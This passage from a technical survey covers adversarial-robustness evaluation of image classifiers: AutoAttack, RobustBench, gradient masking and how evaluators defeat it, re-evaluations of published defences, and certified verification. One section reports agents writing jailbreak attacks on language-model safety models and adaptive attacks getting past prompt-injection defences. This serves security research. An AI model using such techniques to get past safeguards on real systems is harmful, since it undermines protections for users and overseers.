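3. **FAB**, also aimed at nine wrong labels, which looks for the smallest successful change.
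4. **Square Attack**, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on all the images. The table shows the accuracy that remained on four models, named after their developers.

| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0% | 0% | 35.82% | 0% |
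| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

An analyst who used only cross-entropy would have judged the first model almost immune, but it had no robustness. Attacking with the DLR loss revealed this, because rescaling the logits does not weaken that loss. The targeted DLR attack was also the most dependable overall, never trailing the best single attack on any model by more than 12 points. Cross-entropy trailed by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59.

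FAB did best on the second model, where the nearest decision boundary was apparently easier to find than a point of high loss. It failed completely on the third, where Square Attack found adversarial examples that FAB missed. Square Attack was also the strongest single attack on every MNIST model. The attack using cross-entropy loss was rarely the strongest on ordinary models, but it did best on models whose output varies at random.

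The attacks also fool models on partly different images. On the second model, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and all four together reduced it to 29.35%.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one.

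The amount of computation the evaluation needs depends on the model, because later attacks run only on images that earlier ones failed to fool the model with. Scionis and colleagues counted about 192 passes per image for a model with no robustness and 6,691 for one that kept 67.8% accuracy under attack.

### What RobustBench standardises

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every model the same way. The l∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They list each model's clean and robust accuracy, its architecture and any extra training data. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy, they publish that too.

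A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 list, the newest from 2024, and 30 on the ImageNet list.

The original rules exclude three kinds of defence:

- **Models whose gradients are mostly zero**, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on them, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
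- **Models with random components.** The same image can receive different labels on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- **Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input.** Computing a gradient through that process is difficult or very expensive.

Such defences often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust, and each needs an attack designed for it. Croce and colleagues excluded them to keep the ranking reliable, so even a good defence of this kind is not listed.

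The design by Habibi and colleagues is an example, because it starts each calculation from a random internal state. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack for random models, which averages 20 gradient estimates at each step. They warn that their result of 76.63% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard figures.

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that satisfy the rules. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the accuracy of the model by Xiao and colleagues from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy measured by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points, since an attack without gradients should not normally do better. The model may then need an adaptive attack, designed for its particular defence.

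### Scoring the whole curve

RobustBench ranks models at one budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed ranking them by the whole curve, using minimum-norm attacks.

The attack suites were built on 17 models and tested on 13 others. An algorithm repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack most improves the robustness estimate relative to the computation it uses, and stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Each larger suite continues the smaller one, so an analyst can start with a small suite and extend the test later.

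With 12,000 passes, the suites came at least as close to the best known curve as AutoAttack did on all 13 new models under l1, 12 under l2 and 10 under l∞. This comparison somewhat favours the suites, because the best known curve comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. At the standard l∞ budget, the suites matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models.

To score a model, Scionis and colleagues first take, for each image, the result of whichever model resisted best. These results form a reference curve, and the score is

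area under the model's curve / area under the reference curve

The model trained against three norms scores 60.4% under l2, compared with 59.5% for the model that beat it by more than 11 points at the usual budget. Across the range of l2 budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

The choice of norm also matters. The best of 20 CIFAR-10 models under l∞ ranked 13th under l0, 14th under l1 and 16th under l2. A designer who does not know which kind of change an attacker will use should therefore look at curves for several norms.

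The score depends on which other models are in the comparison, and a single number doesn't show where two curves cross. The suites also contain only gradient attacks, so they can overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients.

### Canaries planted in the training data

An average over ordinary test images can hide where a defence is weakest. Jung and Szyller proposed looking for these weak points with canaries, which are training images that the analyst deliberately mislabels.

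The analyst first trains a reference model and selects images close to its decision boundary. The selection score is m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where m is the correct label's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong label. If the model were linear, ε‖∇m‖₁ would be the most that an l∞ change of size ε could reduce m. The analyst then gives each selected image the most likely wrong label and leaves its pixels unchanged.

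The analyst then trains the defended model on the altered data and checks which wrong labels it has learned. Finally, the analyst uses a targeted PGD attack to try to change the model's predictions on those images back to the true labels.

One test used 500 images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, as canaries. The table compares three versions of adversarial training, all attacked with a budget of 8/255.

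| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Wrong labels learned | Canaries changed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

For the first method, the model had learned 337 of the 500 wrong labels, and the attack reversed 307 of those 337. With half the budget, 4/255, the attack reversed 61% of the learned canaries. Across the three methods, robust accuracy differs by less than three points, while the canary result differs by almost 27 points.

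These percentages help compare how defences behave in difficult regions, but they do not measure an attacker's chance of success. The analyst picked fragile images and gave them labels that conflict with the rest of the training data, so it is unsurprising that a small change restores the true label. The audit requires control of the training process and at least one extra training run, so an outside evaluator with only the finished model cannot use it.

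Jung and Szyller also tested two defences that come with mathematical guarantees. The guaranteed distance was much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images (0.061 compared with 0.449 for one defence), but no attack broke a guarantee.

### Average-case robustness

Robust accuracy treats an image as a failure even if only one allowed change in a million fools the model. Probabilistic robustness measures how common such changes are:

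PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for δ drawn at random from a chosen distribution

Probabilistic robustness and robust accuracy can differ widely, as the earlier linear classifier with 1,000 inputs shows. Random changes of 8/255 hardly move its score, so its probabilistic robustness is almost 100%. FGSM flips its decision with the same budget, so the example counts as a failure in robust accuracy.

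An analyst estimates probabilistic robustness by sampling. If 1,000 random changes to an input cause no error, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This estimate is useful for camera noise and other accidental changes, but it does not measure the risk from an attacker, who does not choose changes at random.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed to improve it, and it improved worst-case robustness too. The specialised methods kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between performance on training data and on new data. A designer worried only about accidental changes may therefore prefer them.

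### Screening before the full test

Running every attack on every candidate model takes a lot of compute. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source tool that screens models first. One check scores how well a model's internal features separate the classes, without running an attack, and is about 30 times faster than PGD. Another looks for signs of gradient masking. The tool then runs the full attacks under several norms and other kinds of change.

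The fast score ranked CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.81. Without ties, a τ of 0.81 means that the two rankings put about 90% of model pairs in the same order. The score can therefore help an analyst decide which models to test first, but it is too rough to choose between two models of similar robustness. Its developers validated it only on convolutional networks, so its usefulness for newer transformer-based image models is unknown.

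The tool was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged for gradient masking. That figure does not measure how many masked models the tool missed, so a model that passes the screen should still be tested with the full attacks.

Talluri also found a gap of 23.5 points between the average and worst-case robustness of leading models. Reporting only the average can hide such a gap. For example, a model with robust accuracies of 60%, 55% and 20% under three norms averages 45%, but an attacker who can choose the norm will reduce its accuracy to 20%.

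## Why assessments overstate robustness

An attack can miss a change to the input that would have fooled the model, so a weak test can make a vulnerable model look robust. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences. They attributed much of this to the difficulty of security testing.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

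Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Even a simple rounding step can do this. Suppose the designer of the earlier linear classifier, with 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 4, and the rounded image scores 3. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD moves each value by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so the attack stays at its random starting point and fails.

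Shifting a value by 8 colour steps also shifts its rounded value by exactly 8, so the change that FGSM found for the original classifier still lowers the score by 3.14 and flips the decision. An analyst who ran only PGD would wrongly report that rounding had made the classifier robust.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms of masking that result from a defence's design:

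- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, and so can numerical errors in the code.
- **Random gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence randomly alters the input or the network.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the input through a network many times. If each of 100 passes shrinks the gradient to a tenth, a factor of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ remains, which single precision rounds to zero. If each pass multiplies it by ten, the result is too large to store.

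### How evaluators recover a useful gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged in the forward pass. When computing the gradient in the backward pass, she replaces the step that shatters it with a smooth function that gives similar results.

The simplest replacement for rounding is to pretend that the step does nothing, which gives it a slope of 1. The gradient then has the same signs as without rounding, and PGD moves every value to the edge of the budget. The replacement belongs only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

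When a defence makes gradients random, the attacker averages the gradient over the defence's random choices at every step. This method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), was also used to make the 3D-printed turtle. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +5 in a quarter of the runs and −1 in the rest. A single run gives the wrong direction three times out of four, but the average, +0.5, gives the right one. One defence in the 2018 study switched off neurons at random, and averaging ten runs per step was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0%.

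Vanishing and exploding gradients often come from a loop that cleans the input before classification. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If g is the cleaning loop and f the classifier, she writes the image as h(z), where h is a smooth function such that g(h(z)) = h(z). She then follows the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not pass through the loop. BPDA can also work, by treating the whole loop as a step that does nothing.

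A good gradient does not help an attack if the loss measures the wrong thing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. One defence they studied gives each class its own detector and picks the class with the highest detector score. Its developers had tested it by maximising the highest score of any wrong class.

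Suppose an attack's loss is the highest score among the wrong classes, and that score is 1 while the correct class scores 4. Raising both scores by 5 increases the loss from 1 to 6, but the correct class still scores higher, at 9 to 6. Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the difference between a chosen wrong class's score and the highest score among the other classes, trying each wrong class in turn. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

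### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues applied adaptive attacks, each designed with full knowledge of the defence, to nine methods from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, although one method was a detector not intended as a defence. Seven methods relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove the claims made for them.

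By 2020, nearly all new defences came with results for some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, using only well-known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen development teams replied and confirmed the results.

The table gives examples from both studies.

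| Defence | Study | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of colour values, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleaning with a generative model) | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Several networks with error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% |
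| Several networks trained to differ | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixing the input with other images | 2020 | About 57% | 43.9% |

The random resizing result is for ImageNet, and the others are for CIFAR-10. The l∞ budget was about 8/255, except for the networks trained to differ, where it was 0.01.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the random resizing defence, dismissed an attack over all 12,528 combinations of size and position as computationally impossible. But expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of those combinations at each step.

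The networks trained to differ had no obvious gradient masking. Their developers had stopped the attack too early, after ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to zero.

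k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps about and its gradient is valid only over a minute distance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. That takes 2 million gradient calculations per image, hundreds of times as much computation as AutoAttack, which had left 18.50% accuracy on this defence.

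Adding a defence to adversarial training sometimes made the model less robust. A model trained with coarse colour encoding as the added defence kept 30% accuracy, compared with about 47% for adversarial training alone. This is probably because the defence also weakened the attack used during training, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their results do not give a failure rate for all published defences. They also do not show that every idea was worthless. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences, removes random pixels and reconstructs the image. A classifier trained on these reconstructions without adversarial training kept at least 10% accuracy when the researchers attacked it directly.

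### Errors in the testing software

An attack can also fail because of a programming mistake. The developers of another of the thirteen defences wrote their own version of PGD, which did not take the sign of the gradient. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with Carlini and Wagner's loss, although success rates with the two losses usually differ by only a few percentage points. Without the sign, the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient, and the cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the model is confident. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

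Standard libraries can also contain faulty attacks. In their 2025 study of trust in robustness tests, Cinà and colleagues found attacks that crashed under certain conditions or mishandled the numbering of labels, as well as the large differences between versions of Auto-PGD. They attribute such faults partly to developers who rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and warn that certificates may be invalid if regulators certify models using flawed tests. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

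### Warning signs

An assessor can often recognise a failed test from results that should be impossible or very unlikely. The first five signs below come from Athalye and colleagues, and the last three from Tramèr and colleagues.

- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** The many-step attack can search more widely, so it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The model with coarse colour encoding kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack.
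- **An unlimited budget does not bring 100% success.** With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey. A classifier with ten equally common classes can then be right only 10% of the time. The networks with error-correcting codes still scored nearly 40% at this budget, and their developers took the shape of the curve as evidence against gradient masking.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.** Random changes are a very inefficient attack, so 100,000 of them should not outperform a working gradient.
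- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one.
- **More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy.** The attack had not finished, and the reported figure depends on when the analyst stopped it.
- **An adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence.** It has probably not been adapted properly. This was the clue for the defence that mixes the input with other images.
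- **The result is too good to be plausible.** One defence claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST after changes to 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make a person read a different digit.

A test can show none of these signs and still be unsound. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence with one detector per class to survive, because its design was simple and its developers seemed to have done everything right. They found the problem only when they read the loss closely.

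### Accidental masking in TRADES

Gradient masking can appear even when nobody designed it into the model. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that keeps a model's outputs for original and altered images similar. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-100 models that differed only in random seed. The table compares two of them.

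| Test | Normal run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A designer who compared the two models with PGD would choose the unstable one, which is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The black-box Square Attack did far more damage than PGD, which is the second warning sign in the list.

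With these settings, seven of ten training runs showed masking, meaning that accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. Halving the batch size (the number of images processed before each update) from 256 to 128 raised the number of runs with masking to ten, and doubling it to 512 lowered the number to zero. Doubling the weight on robustness, with the batch size kept at 256, also lowered the number to zero. In some runs, the masking disappeared as training continued.

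The researchers also measured how much the loss could still rise when PGD stopped. For each input value, they multiplied the size of the gradient by the distance the value could still move in the gradient's direction, then added the results. The total is zero if the attack has moved every value as far as it can go in that direction. In the unstable runs, the total rose sharply. Adding random noise to the training images whenever the total passed a threshold reduced the problem.

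Talluri's screening tool uses the same measure to look for masking, but it cannot detect every kind. The rounding defence described earlier has a gradient of zero, so its total is also zero, as it would be after a perfect attack.

### AI agents that break defences

Designing an adaptive attack takes expertise, which limits how many defences anyone can test properly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must write and run an attack that returns altered versions of the images within the budget. An attack counts as successful if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its original level.

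The benchmark contains two sets of defences. The first has 51 implementations from real research code, covering 46 papers. The second has 24 from an online course on testing robustness, whose creators rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
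| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. The exercises therefore poorly predicted how useful an agent would be to an assessor.

An earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, divided the work into four steps and shows where the agents got stuck. The strongest agent on real code, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a form it could attack. It obtained gradients for 22, carried out a useful FGSM attack on 13 and completed a successful many-step attack on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it had attempted any attack.

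Much of the difficulty came from the software. Research code is often poorly documented, and the relevant part may sit among a thousand irrelevant lines. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version does not have. Gradient masking stopped other attempts. One agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples.

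The highest achievable success rate may be below 100%, because a defence that keeps more than half its accuracy against every possible attack will always count as unbroken. The models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training, although giving an agent the attack paper did not improve its results much. The models date from mid-2025, and current agents would probably break more of the real defences.

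In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly write, test and improve algorithms for white-box attacks on language models. Against one safety model, the resulting attacks succeeded on up to 40% of dangerous queries, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. A longer version of *Claudini* reports that the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on, so they still depended heavily on human work.

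*AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive attacks on defences that protect AI agents from instructions hidden in the documents and web pages they read. Five of the ten defences it tested had almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks, but the adaptive attacks got past four of those five. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had also found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks defeat language-model defences.

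### What automated adaptive testing changes

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. They completely broke two defences that the automated tool AutoAttack had only partially broken. Their argument is strongest against tools that run a fixed set of attacks. An AI agent can read a defence's code and write a new attack, much as a human expert would, so how far the argument applies to an agent depends on how good the agent is.

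Cost is the most immediate change. In the March 2025 tests, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. At that price, an assessor can have an agent attack every candidate model, save human experts for those that survive, and repeat the test after each change to the defence. But a designer who keeps adjusting a defence until one agent fails may end up with one that stops only that agent, so the final test should use attacks that weren't used in the design.

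A successful attack by an agent is as conclusive as one by a person if the assessor checks the altered images against the budget and runs them through the original model. A failed attack is much weaker evidence. An assessor who reports one should say how far the agent got, because an agent that never ran the defence has not tested its robustness.

Such checks are straightforward for image classifiers, where the correct label and the budget are fixed in advance. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the corresponding problems for language models are less clearly defined. An agent may produce thousands of possible attacks on a chatbot, but the assessor still has to decide which replies count as failures.

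## Proving that no adversarial example exists nearby

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed. A proof rules out every attack within a stated budget, including those not yet invented. For the earlier linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, calculating that the smallest successful l∞ change is 7.65 colour steps already proves that no attack with a smaller budget can succeed. Such proofs take much more work for deep networks.

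*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A model is robust at an input if no small change to that input alters its output, and certifiable if a computation can prove this. A network may resist every attack without anyone being able to prove that it does. A linear classifier is easy to certify, but the distance within which its output is guaranteed not to change may be tiny.

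Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds at a given budget. If the proofs are valid, it can be lower than the true robust accuracy but not higher. Running a verifier on a finished model is a form of assessment. Certification becomes a defence when the designer changes the model or its training so that more proofs succeed.

### Interval bounds

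The cheapest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a network with inputs x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = h₂ − h₁

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Suppose the network returns label A whenever the output is above 0.75, and the attacker can change each input by up to 0.1.

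| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| h₂ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Output | 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 | 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 |

The lower bound of 0.6 is below 0.75, so IBP cannot prove that the label is safe, even though it is. Both hidden units stay positive, so the output equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which ranges only from 0.8 to 1.2. IBP reached 0.6 by combining the lowest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₁, which needs x₁ = 1.1, and no single input has both values. In a deep network, such errors grow from layer to layer.

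### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. In the example, it finds that x₁ cancels out and gives the exact range. It loses precision only at a unit whose ReLU might be on or off. If the number z entering the ReLU can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, the relaxation encloses the bent function between straight lines:

0 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

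Move the inputs to 0.5 and 0.5, with the same budget. Now x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.2 to 0.2, and the upper line is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1. The output is therefore at least

(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.1

The smallest value of this expression is 0.7, when both inputs are 0.4. IBP would give 0.6. The relaxation's bound is closer to the output's true minimum, but still too loose to prove that the output stays above 0.75.

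Branch-and-bound splits the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the ReLU is on and the output is 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the ReLU is off and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The two cases cover every allowed input, so the proof is complete.

A verifier keeps splitting until its bounds are tight enough for a proof, it finds a counterexample, or it runs out of time. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 20 units can produce more than a million. Given enough time, complete verification always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but no known method avoids this growth in general.

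### What verifiers can settle

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on equally priced hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The properties include the robustness of image classifiers and the safety of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

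The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on a graphics card. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108. Many of the problems were easy, since a deliberately simple entry that ran PGD and then tried linear bounds without splitting settled 1,551 of them.

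Image classifiers were often harder, with less than 94% of problems settled. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 problems. On a set of 45 traffic-sign problems, it found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any case robust.

When a verifier runs out of time on some images, it can be impossible to tell which of two models is more robust. In one benchmark built from six networks trained to be certifiable, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image. At an l∞ budget of 2/255, it certified 66.04% of images for one CIFAR-10 network and ran out of time on another 6.58%. For a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

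These proofs can be wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One leading tool, NeuralSAT, received 94 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one. On 200 problems about vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full credit, but some of its proofs could still be wrong. In the long term, the organisers want tools to output proofs that others can check.

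### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's units. It adds fresh random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every input value. If the network gives a noisy copy the winning label with probability p, the majority label cannot change within an l2 distance of

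R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1.28 for 0.9. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The formula works because noise smooths the network's decisions. As Brau and colleagues explain, moving the input a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ, however irregular the original network is. Here Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1.28 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the input must move at least 0.64 before Φ⁻¹(p) can reach 0, where the label could lose its majority.

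This calculation assumes that all the other votes could go to one rival label. A more precise version also uses the runner-up's probability, p₂, and gives a radius of σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If the runner-up has a probability of 0.04, the radius rises to 0.76.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the analyst has to estimate it. In their tests of certified defences, Jung and Szyller used 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image to choose the label and another 10,000 to estimate p. They used a lower confidence limit on p in the formula, with an error probability of 0.001. The classifier abstained when that limit was below 0.5.

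With these settings and σ = 0.5, 9,000 votes out of 10,000 certify a radius of about 0.61 instead of 0.64. A 90% majority of 100 votes certifies only 0.38. The maximum radius, from a unanimous vote, is 1.6 with 10,000 copies and 1.9 with ten times as many.

The guarantee is also probabilistic. For each image, there is up to a 0.1% chance that the lower limit on p is too high, making the radius too large, so an analyst should allow for about ten such errors among 10,000 images. Smoothing also slows the model down because every prediction needs many passes, although they can run in parallel. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear version of the model, which made certification nearly ten times faster.

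Smoothing can be applied to any classifier, but one with ordinary training classifies noisy images poorly. The same paper lists results for an earlier method that uses Laplace noise and certifies l1 distances. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the method's certified accuracy was 12.8% with ordinary training and 60.4% with training on noisy images.

Another option is to put a denoiser in front of the classifier, usually a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the denoiser misjudges the noise, so it passes slightly unfamiliar images to the classifier. Training the classifier to tolerate such images improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

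### Training a network for certification

According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), networks trained on adversarial examples often withstand attacks, but verifiers usually cannot certify them in a reasonable time. Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the loss. For each training image, the designer uses IBP to calculate a lower bound on the margin between the correct label's score and each rival's, then trains the network as if an attacker had reduced the margins to those bounds. If the resulting loss is small, the loss is small under every allowed attack.

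Surprisingly, training with the loosest bounds produces the best networks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report that tighter relaxations consistently do worse. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss change abruptly, so it is harder to minimise. However, training with IBP alone restricts the network so much that clean accuracy suffers.

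The leading methods for l∞ budgets therefore combine IBP with an attack. One of them trains on the blended margin

(1 − α) · (margin under PGD) + α · (lowest margin under IBP)

If the margin is 1.0 under PGD and −2.0 under IBP, the blend is 0.7 with α = 0.1 and −0.5 with α = 0.5. The blend is not a valid bound, so the designer still needs a verifier after training. De Palma adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the certifiable network is trained to match, as do Melis and colleagues. Melis and colleagues found that matching the teacher's output scores gave up to 5.4 points higher certified accuracy than matching its internal features.

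A different approach limits the network's sensitivity directly. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output scores never move more than L times as far as the input does. For l2 changes, the label is then safe within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L · √2)

The √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. If L is 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. Computing the radius takes a single pass through the network and no sampling.

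A small L is hard to get. Multiplying the layers' limits together gives a valid L, but ten layers that can each triple a change give L = 59,049. A score gap of 10 then certifies a radius of about 0.0001. Designers avoid this by building every layer with a limit of 1, typically from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They must also train the network to keep its scores well apart.

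In a comparison by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a score gap of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a change of about 0.07 to the image could close it. A Lipschitz network certified the same image to a radius of 0.24. Standard attention layers, which transformers depend on, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

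### The best certified accuracies

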